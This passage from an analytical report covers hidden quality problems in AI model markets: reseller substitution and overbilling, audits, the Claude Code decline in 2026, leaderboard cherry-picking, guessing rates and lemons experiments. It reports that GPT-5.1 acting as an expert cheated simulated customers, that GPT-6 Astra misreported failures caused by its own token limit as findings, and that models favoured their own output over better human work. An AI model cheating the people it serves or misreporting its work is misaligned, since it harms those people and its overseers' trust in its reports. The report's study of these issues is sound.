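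A dishonest seller can run the true model and overstate the number of tokens it processed. If the provider in the earlier example reports 1,300 tokens for every 1,000 it processes, it collects $1.30 per batch instead of $1.00, the same extra $0.30 it would gain by using the compressed copy. Since the answers come from the true model, comparing texts will not reveal the fraud.

Customers can check part of the bill by counting the tokens in their prompts and in the answers. Lin, Wan and colleagues did this for gateways, the kind of service that Vercel runs (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, 2026). They multiplied the counts by the advertised prices, allowing for the discount that many sellers give on text the model has recently processed, and compared the result with the amount charged. Among ten commercial gateways, they found charges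 that differed from the advertised prices and models that had been substituted without notice.

They also looked for gateways that save money by dropping the early part of a conversation. In a 25-turn test, they told the model a preference, changed it halfway through and asked for it at the end. Models accessed through some gateways recalled less than they should have.

Reasoning models are harder to check because providers often bill for reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. Nobody outside the company can count those tokens, so this part of the bill is close to a credence good for the customer.

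To estimate how much customers lose, Zhang and colleagues ran 1,273 queries on GPT-5, which cost $14.84 at OpenAI. The tokens that the three resellers returned were worth only $5.35 to $7.77 at OpenAI's prices, and Zhang and colleagues treat the difference as the resellers' gain. But a reseller that bills by the token charges less for a shorter answer, so the gap is overbilling only if the reseller charged for the missing tokens. Otherwise, it shows that the answers were much shorter than GPT-5's, which is another sign of a different model or different settings.

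### Why cheap tests haven't ended the cheating

Auditing has become very cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used five prompts that ask a model to choose from a list of letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in which options they choose most often, as in the red-and-blue example above. When the seller had replaced the model completely, sending each prompt 50 times was enough to give the right verdict more than 99 percent of the time for each of the four models whose costs they studied. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

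Economists can predict how much cheating should remain by treating the situation as an inspection game. Sellers cheat if customers never audit, but if customers always audit, sellers stop cheating and the audits become a waste of money, so customers give them up. In the stable outcome, customers audit just often enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, and sellers cheat just often enough to make an audit worth its cost.

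Suppose a customer would lose $100 a month to a cheating seller, and an audit costs $5 and always recovers the loss. An audit is worth its cost only if the seller cheats at least 5 percent of the time, so in the stable outcome the seller cheats 5 percent of the time. If an audit instead cost about $0.05, Miao and colleagues' highest price, the cheating rate should fall to 0.05 percent.

Every audit in the table found much more than that, for several likely reasons. The queries are cheap, but setting up the test takes time. If that time costs $50, the model predicts cheating 50 percent of the time. Many customers have probably never heard of these tests. Each customer would also rather wait for someone else to do the audit, because a published result protects everyone.

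Sellers can also learn to recognize the test. Few real customers ask for a random color 50 times, so a reseller could send those requests to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Fang and colleagues' method makes this harder by using fresh factual questions, and an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. Miao and colleagues found that changes in settings could make an honest seller fail their test, so a reseller confronted with a bad result may have a plausible excuse.

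Marketplaces have more reason to run audits than any single customer, since they can spread the cost over all their users and a scandal would damage their reputations. On OpenRouter, providers can declare how far they have compressed a model, and customers can choose one provider and turn off automatic switching to others. This lets honest providers sell compressed models openly. But in their most sensitive test, Fang and colleagues found that one provider's copy of DeepSeek V3.2 differed from the reference in ways that its declared compression didn't explain.

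Marketplaces and gateways also create an opportunity to cheat. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a gateway chooses the provider for each request, decides when to fall back on another and keeps the usage record that determines the charge. Even with proof that the gateway runs honest software, the customer still needs to know where that software sent each request.

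Some resellers sort their products openly too. One of the three that Zhang and colleagues tested drew on more than 54 suppliers and labeled some of its offers as reduced in capability or unstable but cheap. Zhang and colleagues tested only the offers it labeled official. In Fang and colleagues' audit, seven resellers sold Claude Opus 4.6 in a cheap tier and a more expensive one. The cheap tier failed at five of them and the expensive tier at one.

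Customers who pick the cheap tier may suspect its quality is low, in which case the low quality isn't fully hidden. Across resellers, though, price is a poor guide to quality. Zhang and colleagues found no link between a reseller's price relative to the official one and how much accuracy its customers lost, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

### Whether bad sellers drive out good ones

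Established honest sellers show little sign of losing customers or closing, as they would if substitution were unraveling the market. In 2024, three inference providers passed every test while competing directly with others that failed. The developers whose models resellers fake most often also still sell plenty of the real models. Most of the failures in Fang and colleagues' audit involved Claude models, yet Anthropic still received most of the spending on Vercel's gateway in July 2026.

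There is less evidence about resellers. Some offers are honest and others are not, sometimes at the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the identity check at all three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested, even though two of them sold it below Google's price. But these audits are snapshots, and nobody has followed the same resellers long enough to learn whether the honest ones close sooner.

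The evidence so far suggests that cheating is common among unofficial resellers but hasn't spread far beyond them. Most customers in the United States or Europe can avoid the problem by buying from the developer. Customers in countries where the developer doesn't sell can get the model only from unofficial resellers, so a lemons-style decline is most likely in those markets. Good open-weight models limit how much cheating these customers have to tolerate, because they can run such models themselves or buy access from a local company.

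## Checking whether a product gets worse after purchase

Buying directly from the developer protects a customer from counterfeits, but the developer can still change the product after the customer has paid. In spring 2026, many subscribers to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, found it worse than it had been in February, although the price and the model names hadn't changed. Audits designed to catch dishonest resellers can't detect such changes, because they use the developer's own answers as the reference.

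### What can change under one name

A customer uses the model's parameters together with surrounding software, often called the harness, which controls what the model reads and how long it works. A developer can change at least six things without announcing a new model.

- Reasoning effort is how long the model works before it answers. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), an entry from February 4 discloses that OpenAI had lowered the thinking time on two settings of GPT-5.2 on January 10, and had lowered a third, called Extended, by mistake.
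- The system prompt can tell the model to keep its answers short, for example.
- Memory handling determines what the model can still see of a long conversation. The software may delete early parts or replace them with a summary.
- Routing sends some requests to a different model. Until September 2026, OpenAI switched paying voice users to a smaller model once they reached a usage limit.
- Compression saves a developer money just as it does an inference provider.
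- Usage limits determine how much work a subscription buys. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI told some subscribers to its $200 plan that it was reducing their allowance at the same price. It canceled the reduction a month later.

Developers have more reason to cut quality in subscriptions than in metered access. A subscriber pays the same whether the model runs for ten seconds or sixty, so the company keeps whatever it saves by running it for less time. Under metered access, the same cut also lowers the customer's bill, so the company loses revenue.

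### Claude Code in spring 2026

By mid-April, users were posting side-by-side answers that they said showed a decline. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that many suspected Anthropic of weakening Claude to save computing power for its Mythos models. Anthropic said that it had lowered the default reasoning effort, but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. A week later, it published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

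On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and the extra thinking used up customers' allowances. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

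On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it also deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude continued editing code without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things and repeat itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

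On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. A later test showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Only the effort cut was a deliberate trade of quality for speed and lower usage. The deletion of reasoning on every turn was a programming error, and probably expensive, because it stopped Anthropic's servers from reusing text they had already processed. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic added the brevity instruction deliberately, but says it didn't expect it to harm coding.

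However, all three changes began as attempts to save time or tokens. A company that constantly looks for such savings and measures quality imperfectly will tend to lower quality by accident more often than it raises it. Customers can therefore end up with a worse product even if nobody at the company intended it.

Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the complaints at first, for several reasons.

- The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. In early March, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.
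- The deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. A test that starts a new session and runs straight through would never trigger it.
- Some staff were using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also got in the way, and one of them hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.
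- The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the drop only when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did.

The three changes may not account for every complaint. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?*, Laurenzo, a senior AI leader at the chipmaker AMD, had published a long analysis of Claude Code logs. The analysis estimated that the model's depth of thinking had dropped by about 67 percent by late February, before any of the three changes. Anthropic replied in the discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks* that Claude Code had started hiding the model's reasoning from users, so the analysis may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But Anthropic also said that since February 9 it had let the model decide how long to think, a change its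 later explanation doesn't mention. That change may have done no harm, but customers have no way to check.

### Other cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic had similar problems the previous summer. Its report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its models. The first began on August 5 and sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The second bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word.

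Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. However, InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, as saying that the company had capacity problems for much of July and August.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs too, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't reported. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. Seven months later, its tests again failed to reproduce the problems customers were seeing. This time the faults were in Claude Code rather than the servers.

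OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its own coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the investigation found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. Accuracy fell when Codex summarized the same conversation several times, which had become more common. A bug also made the model switch languages mid-answer in under 0.25 percent of sessions.

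The investigation seems to have missed another fault in the Codex program, which OpenAI had shipped on October 1. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer who goes by johnzfitch describes finding it. He or she reported the fault on January 8, 2026, and it was fixed the next day. An outsider could trace the cause because OpenAI publishes the program's code.

In spring 2025, Google replaced the March 25 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the May 6 version, even for a paying customer who requested the earlier one, as the customer's log in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* shows. Google promised early notice of any future switch in the thread *Massive Regression* on its developer forum. These were preview versions, which customers could expect to change, but a date in a model's name suggests that the version is fixed.

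The May version was also worse in some respects. When Google released another update in June, its product lead Logan Kilpatrick said the new version closed the gap on "03-25 regressions", according to *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Customers who had chosen the March version therefore spent some weeks with a model that Google later acknowledged was worse for some uses.

### How a famous test misled people

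Testing a model twice and comparing the scores can give the wrong answer, as happened with the best-known study of this kind. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its most widely reported result came from asking whether 500 numbers were prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 was right 97.6 percent of the time in March and 2.4 percent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

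The 500 numbers in the original study were all prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 non-prime numbers. The March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "not prime", so the June model scored far better on these numbers. They concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but that the original study gave no evidence that the model had become less capable.

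Chen and colleagues then revised the paper with a test of 500 primes and 500 other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. A model that always answered "prime" or always answered "not prime" would score 50 percent on this test, so Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation fits the June result but not the March one. If the March model still classified 97.6 percent of the primes correctly, it must have classified roughly 70 percent of the other numbers correctly.

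The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, and most non-primes in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is easy to check. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. The March model could apparently do the easy checks but not the hard ones. By June it mostly answered without doing the checks, even though the prompt told it to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. For a customer who relied on that prompt, the product had become worse, even if a different prompt would have restored the ability.

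The programming test had a different problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without changes fell from 52 to 10 percent from March to June because the June version put formatting marks around its code, despite the instruction to return only code. Its programming had improved. With the marks removed, 70 percent of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52 percent in March.

The study also compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side. It therefore shows that a newer version can be worse for some uses, but not that OpenAI secretly changed a version after customers chose it.

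### How to test a complaint

A customer who suspects a decline can do much better than that with some preparation.

1. Before anything seems wrong, collect tasks from real work whose results are easy to check. Include long sessions and sessions with a break, since the Claude Code bug appeared only after a break.
2. Run the same tasks on a schedule, at busy and quiet hours. If quality falls only at busy times, a shortage of computing power is the likely cause.
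3. Log the settings, the program's version, the length of each answer and the model name that the service returns. In February 2026, a customer who felt that Codex had changed found in the logs that GPT-5.2 was answering requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes. The apparent cause was a safety filter that had wrongly flagged some accounts.
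4. Compare the suspect product with a version that hasn't changed, such as a dated model or the same model on another company's cloud. The August 2025 routing bug affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and almost none on Google's, so either would have made a good comparison.
5. Hide the labels from whoever judges the answers.

The test also needs to include enough tasks. Suppose a model normally completes 80 percent of tasks, but only 60 percent when requests go to the wrong server. If 16 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall rate drops by 3.2 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a customer would need to run about 2,600 tasks before the change and as many after it. If only 0.8 percent are misrouted, the drop is 0.16 points, and the customer would need nearly a million tasks in each period. Comparing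 results task by task reduces these numbers, but few customers could have measured the August fault in its first three weeks.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adds checks on the test itself. The tester first compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by chance. The tester then makes changes of known size to find the smallest change the test can detect. A report of "no change" should include the largest change the test could have missed. Kaplan deliberately altered two small models and found that a single overall score missed the shift, which was concentrated in a few kinds of behavior. When one of the models reasoned before answering, most of the change did not show in its answers, so results at one effort setting may not hold at another.

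Rising expectations are harder to account for, because the customer changes along with the product. When people complained about GPT-4 in 2023, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that they were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. Customers also move on to harder work. Tibo found that Codex users were connecting more and more outside tools, while OpenAI's tests favored simple setups.

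Saved answers can help distinguish a worse product from higher expectations. An investigator can mix answers from January with today's answers to the same prompts and ask people to rate them without seeing the dates. If the ratings are equal but satisfaction has fallen, expectations have probably risen. If a fixed, dated version is still on sale, the investigator can also check whether its users are complaining more. If they are, a change in the product can't be the reason.

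The complaints of late summer 2026 haven't been tested this way. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected about two days of Reddit posts in August, in which users said Perplexity's answers had become shorter and Codex allowances ran out sooner. In September, de6u99er complained in *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?* that Opus was ignoring project rules and breaking working code. Satisfied users rarely post, so these complaints can't show how common a problem is, but they suggest what to measure. Anyone with old Perplexity answers could compare their word counts with those of new ones. One developer said DeepSeek's model worked well when bought directly but badly through another company's software, which calls for testing that software rather than DeepSeek.

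### How long the declines lasted

| Change | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 (main fix) | 30 |
| Fault in the Codex program | October 1, 2025 | January 9, 2026 | 100 |
| Extended thinking lowered by mistake in ChatGPT | January 10, 2026 | February 4, 2026 | 25 |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 |
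| Claude Code deleting its reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 |
| Brevity instruction in Claude Code | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 |

Most of these declines lasted a few weeks, long enough for a subscriber to pay at least one monthly bill for a worse product. Quality was therefore hidden in the short run, sometimes even from the developer. But reputation can still work with a delay of about a month, because the premium needed under Shapiro's formula is then tiny.

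Customers did punish Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in April that several heavy users said they had canceled their subscriptions. Anthropic reversed the changes, explained them in detail and reset every subscriber's usage limits. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints had turned out to be "grounded in real problems". In a lemons-style decline, Anthropic would have kept the savings and rivals would have made the same cuts to match its costs.

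The table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it can't include declines that nobody noticed. Five of the six cases involve coding agents or faults that badly affected them, and programmers find out quickly when code doesn't work. If a chatbot lost its earlier reasoning while summarizing contracts, its users might never complain.

Even the programmers could establish only that something had gone wrong. They had to rely on Anthropic for the cause, because only Anthropic had the records of what it had changed and why. Some users suspected that it had lowered the default effort to free up computers for Mythos, and the public evidence would look much the same if it had. An outside inspector could find out by comparing the internal discussion of each change with the company's spare computing power that week.

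## Checking whether buyers can tell good from bad

A market is unlikely to unravel if buyers can tell good products from bad ones before they pay. The most direct test is to offer people AI systems of known quality and see which ones they choose. But real buyers also have help, mainly from published rankings, so this section starts with how reliable those rankings are.

### How rankings are made

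A model's benchmark score can depend on who runs the test and how. Reiter (2025) writes that Alejandro Cuadron reran SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI's change to the test may have been justifiable, but that it made the company's score useless for comparing o1 with other models.

Buyers may also be unable to tell whether the benchmark itself is sound. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one and judged three flawed (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). It didn't have enough information to decide on the other four.

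The best-known alternative is the voting site LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Users write their own questions, so developers can't simply memorize a fixed list of answers. The site converts votes into ratings with a formula like the one used to rank chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, voters should prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 100-point lead means winning about 64 votes in 100, while a 10-point lead means winning about 51. Many models have similar ratings, so a model can rank several places above another that voters like almost as much.

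### Publishing the best of many ratings

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. It found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published the rating of only one. Between January and March 2025, Google privately tested 10 versions, and Meta tested 27 just before releasing Llama 4.

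A developer that does this can benefit from luck alone. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by submitting two identical copies of a small model without telling the site they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered that this difference was within the margin of error, about 20 points either way. That was right, but a developer that publishes only its best rating benefits from this kind of error. If Meta's 27 versions had been identical and had the same margin, the best rating would on average have been a little over 20 points too high. That equals only about 3 extra votes in 100, but it could lift a model past several rivals.

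The operators also pointed out that people keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of luck fades. They estimated the remaining advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. They had good reason to reject the much larger gain in one of the paper's simulations, because its size depended on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the versions varied. The paper also reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

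Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies, on social media, didn't address the cherry-picking. In a longer response, it promised to mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel.

New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer choosing the version that suits Arena's voters best. LMArena defends this practice by arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if voters and paying customers want the same things, but Singh and colleagues found some evidence that they may not. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. A language model judged that test, so the gain among human voters might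 be smaller. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is an extreme case. According to Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, Meta tuned one version for the leaderboard. When someone asked it for the time, it produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer. Nothing guarantees that the version on the leaderboard is the one the developer sells, Singh and colleagues note, so voters may be rating a product that customers can't buy.

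Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them, about the rate expected if the votes were random. The votes are unlikely to be random, though, because random votes would give every model about the same rating, and Arena's ratings differ widely. It is more likely that voters consistently reward something besides accuracy, such as a confident tone and neat formatting, or that the sample contained many close calls.

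Few parties to this dispute are neutral. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product. Still, the two sides disagree less about the facts than about how much the facts matter. A buyer can learn something from a 100-point lead on Arena but very little from a 10-point lead.

### Rankings compared with real work

Even an accurate ranking can mislead a buyer whose needs differ from the average. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on a set of 206 professional tasks but did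 badly on the software engineering ones. Although nobody had hidden any information, a programmer who bought the top-ranked model could have chosen the wrong one.

Epoch has also tested models on its own employees' work, which gives a better idea of what an employer would get. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

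In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or revised the models' work on every task if a person had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were obvious, such as a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, but others were easy to miss. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusions would have attributed the failures to the models rather than to the token limit.

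Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly equal scores at the top of Epoch's index. But in a second round of work tasks in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a difference the index didn't show: Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer can't safely rely on them to do the checking.

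Part of the 17-point gap could be due to chance, since Epoch's set of tasks is small and comes from a single employer. But Epoch could clearly judge the work it was getting, because its staff do these tasks all the time, have good human examples to compare with and spent hours on the grading. After finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

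### How often models guess

Customers have more trouble judging factual answers outside their own field, because they can't easily tell a confident guess from knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models guess, using factual questions in fields such as law, health and business that the models can decline to answer. The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30, its guessing rate is 10/40, or 25 percent.

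The rates differ widely among leading models. In October and November 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A low guessing rate doesn't make a model good. In September, the model with the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1 percent, was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declines to answer almost every question. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, and a net score, which rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures imply the following results for 100 questions.

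| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but by this calculation it guessed on about 70 percent of the questions it couldn't get right. Carbon had the highest net score. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon would usually be safer for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who checks every one might still prefer Fable.

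Developers don't seem to have gamed this test by training on its published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average difference between public and private scores was only 0.2 points. Buyers who look up the results can therefore learn something about a model that would be very hard to notice in ordinary use. But they have to know the test exists, and a buyer who looks only at accuracy would pick the model that gives more wrong answers.

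### An experiment with hidden lemons

In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested directly whether people can avoid bad AI systems. They recruited 330 people online and asked each to make 30 decisions. Ten were about whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents, for each correct decision and learned right away whether it was correct.

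Good systems were right 90 percent of the time. Lemons were right 15 percent of the time, far less than the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Each participant faced a market with 3, 6 or 9 lemons in 10, but nobody told them how many.

Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others saw accuracy labels, which exposed two-thirds of the lemons. The remaining third had the same high accuracy label as the good systems, but poor training data made them unreliable in use. Each of these six groups had 50 people. Another 30 people, all in the market with 9 lemons, could also see the quality of the training data, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

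Erlei and colleagues expected people working on their own to be right about 55 percent of the time. The table shows how often someone who delegated would be right, given the accuracy of the two types of system.

| Lemons in 10 | Picks a system at random | Avoids systems with a low accuracy label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% |

So an average participant without labels should have delegated everything in the market with 3 lemons and nothing in the other two. With labels, delegating would also have been worthwhile in the market with 6 lemons.

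Participants delegated less when there were more lemons, but they didn't adjust nearly enough. Across people with and without labels, they delegated about 60 percent of decisions when there were 3 lemons, 48 percent when there were 6 and 33 percent when there were 9. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were 3 and underestimated it when there were 6 or 9, and their estimates didn't improve much over time. This is surprising because someone who delegated ten decisions at random in the worst market would have seen about eight go wrong.

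The labels helped people choose better systems, but didn't change how often they delegated. With 3 lemons, people who saw labels got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every 10 than people who didn't. With 6 lemons the gain was 0.8, and with 9 it was too small to distinguish from zero. Without labels, participants earned 39 fewer coins per task with 6 lemons than with 3. Participants with 6 lemons and labels earned only 14 fewer than those with 3 lemons and no labels. An incomplete label can therefore make up for much of a decline in average quality, as long as the market still has enough good products.

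Participants who could identify the good system with certainty almost always chose it when they delegated. But they delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct decisions out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI in general. Some buyers will therefore turn down a good product even when they can tell it is good, so low use of AI is weak evidence that lemons have disappointed buyers.

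This experiment tests how buyers behave, but it can't show a market unraveling. Prices and sellers were fixed, so good sellers couldn't leave, bad ones couldn't undercut them, and no seller could cut quality after seeing what buyers chose. The set of systems also changed after every decision to prevent participants from finding a good one and staying with it, which most customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can do. The experiment is more like picking an unfamiliar app or an unauthorized reseller, where experience with one seller doesn't help much in judging the next.

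The participants' mistakes would have two different effects in a market with flexible prices. Buyers who overestimate the number of lemons in a mostly good market will offer too little, and if the error is large enough, good sellers will leave a market that could have supported them. In a bad market, buyers who underestimate the number will overpay, which keeps good sellers in business, as in the earlier example of two AI services.

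### When the buyers are language models

People may soon leave much of their shopping to AI agents, which could in principle compare sellers more carefully than people do. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested this in simulated markets for expert services such as car repair or medical treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both the experts and the customers. Unlike in the previous experiment, experts set their own prices and customers could stay out of the market.

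In each market, four experts competed for four customers. Every customer had either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and only the experts knew which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A customer gained 10 if the treatment worked and nothing if it didn't, and had to pay either way. Customers who opted out got 1.6.

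Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules. Under the first, experts could do as they liked. Under the second, called verifiability, customers could see which treatment they had received, so experts couldn't charge for the expensive one after providing the cheap one. Under the third, called liability, experts had to fix the problem.

In theory, customers can use prices to find an honest expert when treatments are verifiable. Suppose one expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, and earns 1 on either. That expert has no reason to recommend the wrong treatment, so the customer always gets the problem fixed, pays 5 on average and ends up 5 ahead. Another expert charges 3 and 6, and earns 1 on the cheap treatment but nothing on the expensive one. If selfish, this expert always provides the cheap treatment. The customer then pays 3, has a 50 percent chance of a cure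 and ends up only 2 ahead on average, despite the lower prices.

The simulated customers mostly failed to make this calculation. They looked at how high the prices were rather than at the incentives those prices gave experts. When each market ran only once, customers largely stayed away unless experts were liable or were told to maximize everyone's total gains. This resembles the complete collapse in Akerlof's model, but it wasn't caused by better sellers leaving, because all the sellers were of one type and could choose to cheat.

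When the same agents played 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers entered the market. But experts continued to cheat unless their instructions told them to care about others. In some markets, customers could recognize experts they had dealt with before, but this had only small and inconsistent effects on honesty. Verifiability didn't reliably help either. Compared with people in an earlier laboratory experiment, the AI customers bought more often, paid less and gave more of their business to a few experts.

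Customers gained most when experts were told to care about others. Efficiency-minded experts hardly ever cheated, and in the one-shot markets they charged so little that they ruined themselves. Experts told to dislike unequal outcomes rarely undertreated customers but overtreated them more often.

Erlei and Meub also describe earlier experiments, from 2025, that included human experts and customers. In those one-shot markets, total gains were generally higher when everyone was human than when the experts were AIs, partly because the customers were more trusting. AI experts earned more than human ones, at their customers' expense. Most human experts let a language model decide for them when they could, and many instructed it to maximize the total gain instead of their own profit. When customers could see these instructions, selfish experts lost business and the market did better than one with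 only people, but this advantage disappeared when the instructions were hidden.

These results suggest that how an AI shopping agent interprets prices matters more than how much it knows. An agent that looks for the lowest price per token could reward the sellers with the strongest reason to cut quality. Newer models may reason better than GPT-5.1 did, but they would face a harder problem outside the laboratory. The simulated customers knew exactly what each treatment cost the expert, whereas AI companies rarely publish what it costs them to run a model.

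### A false accuracy claim

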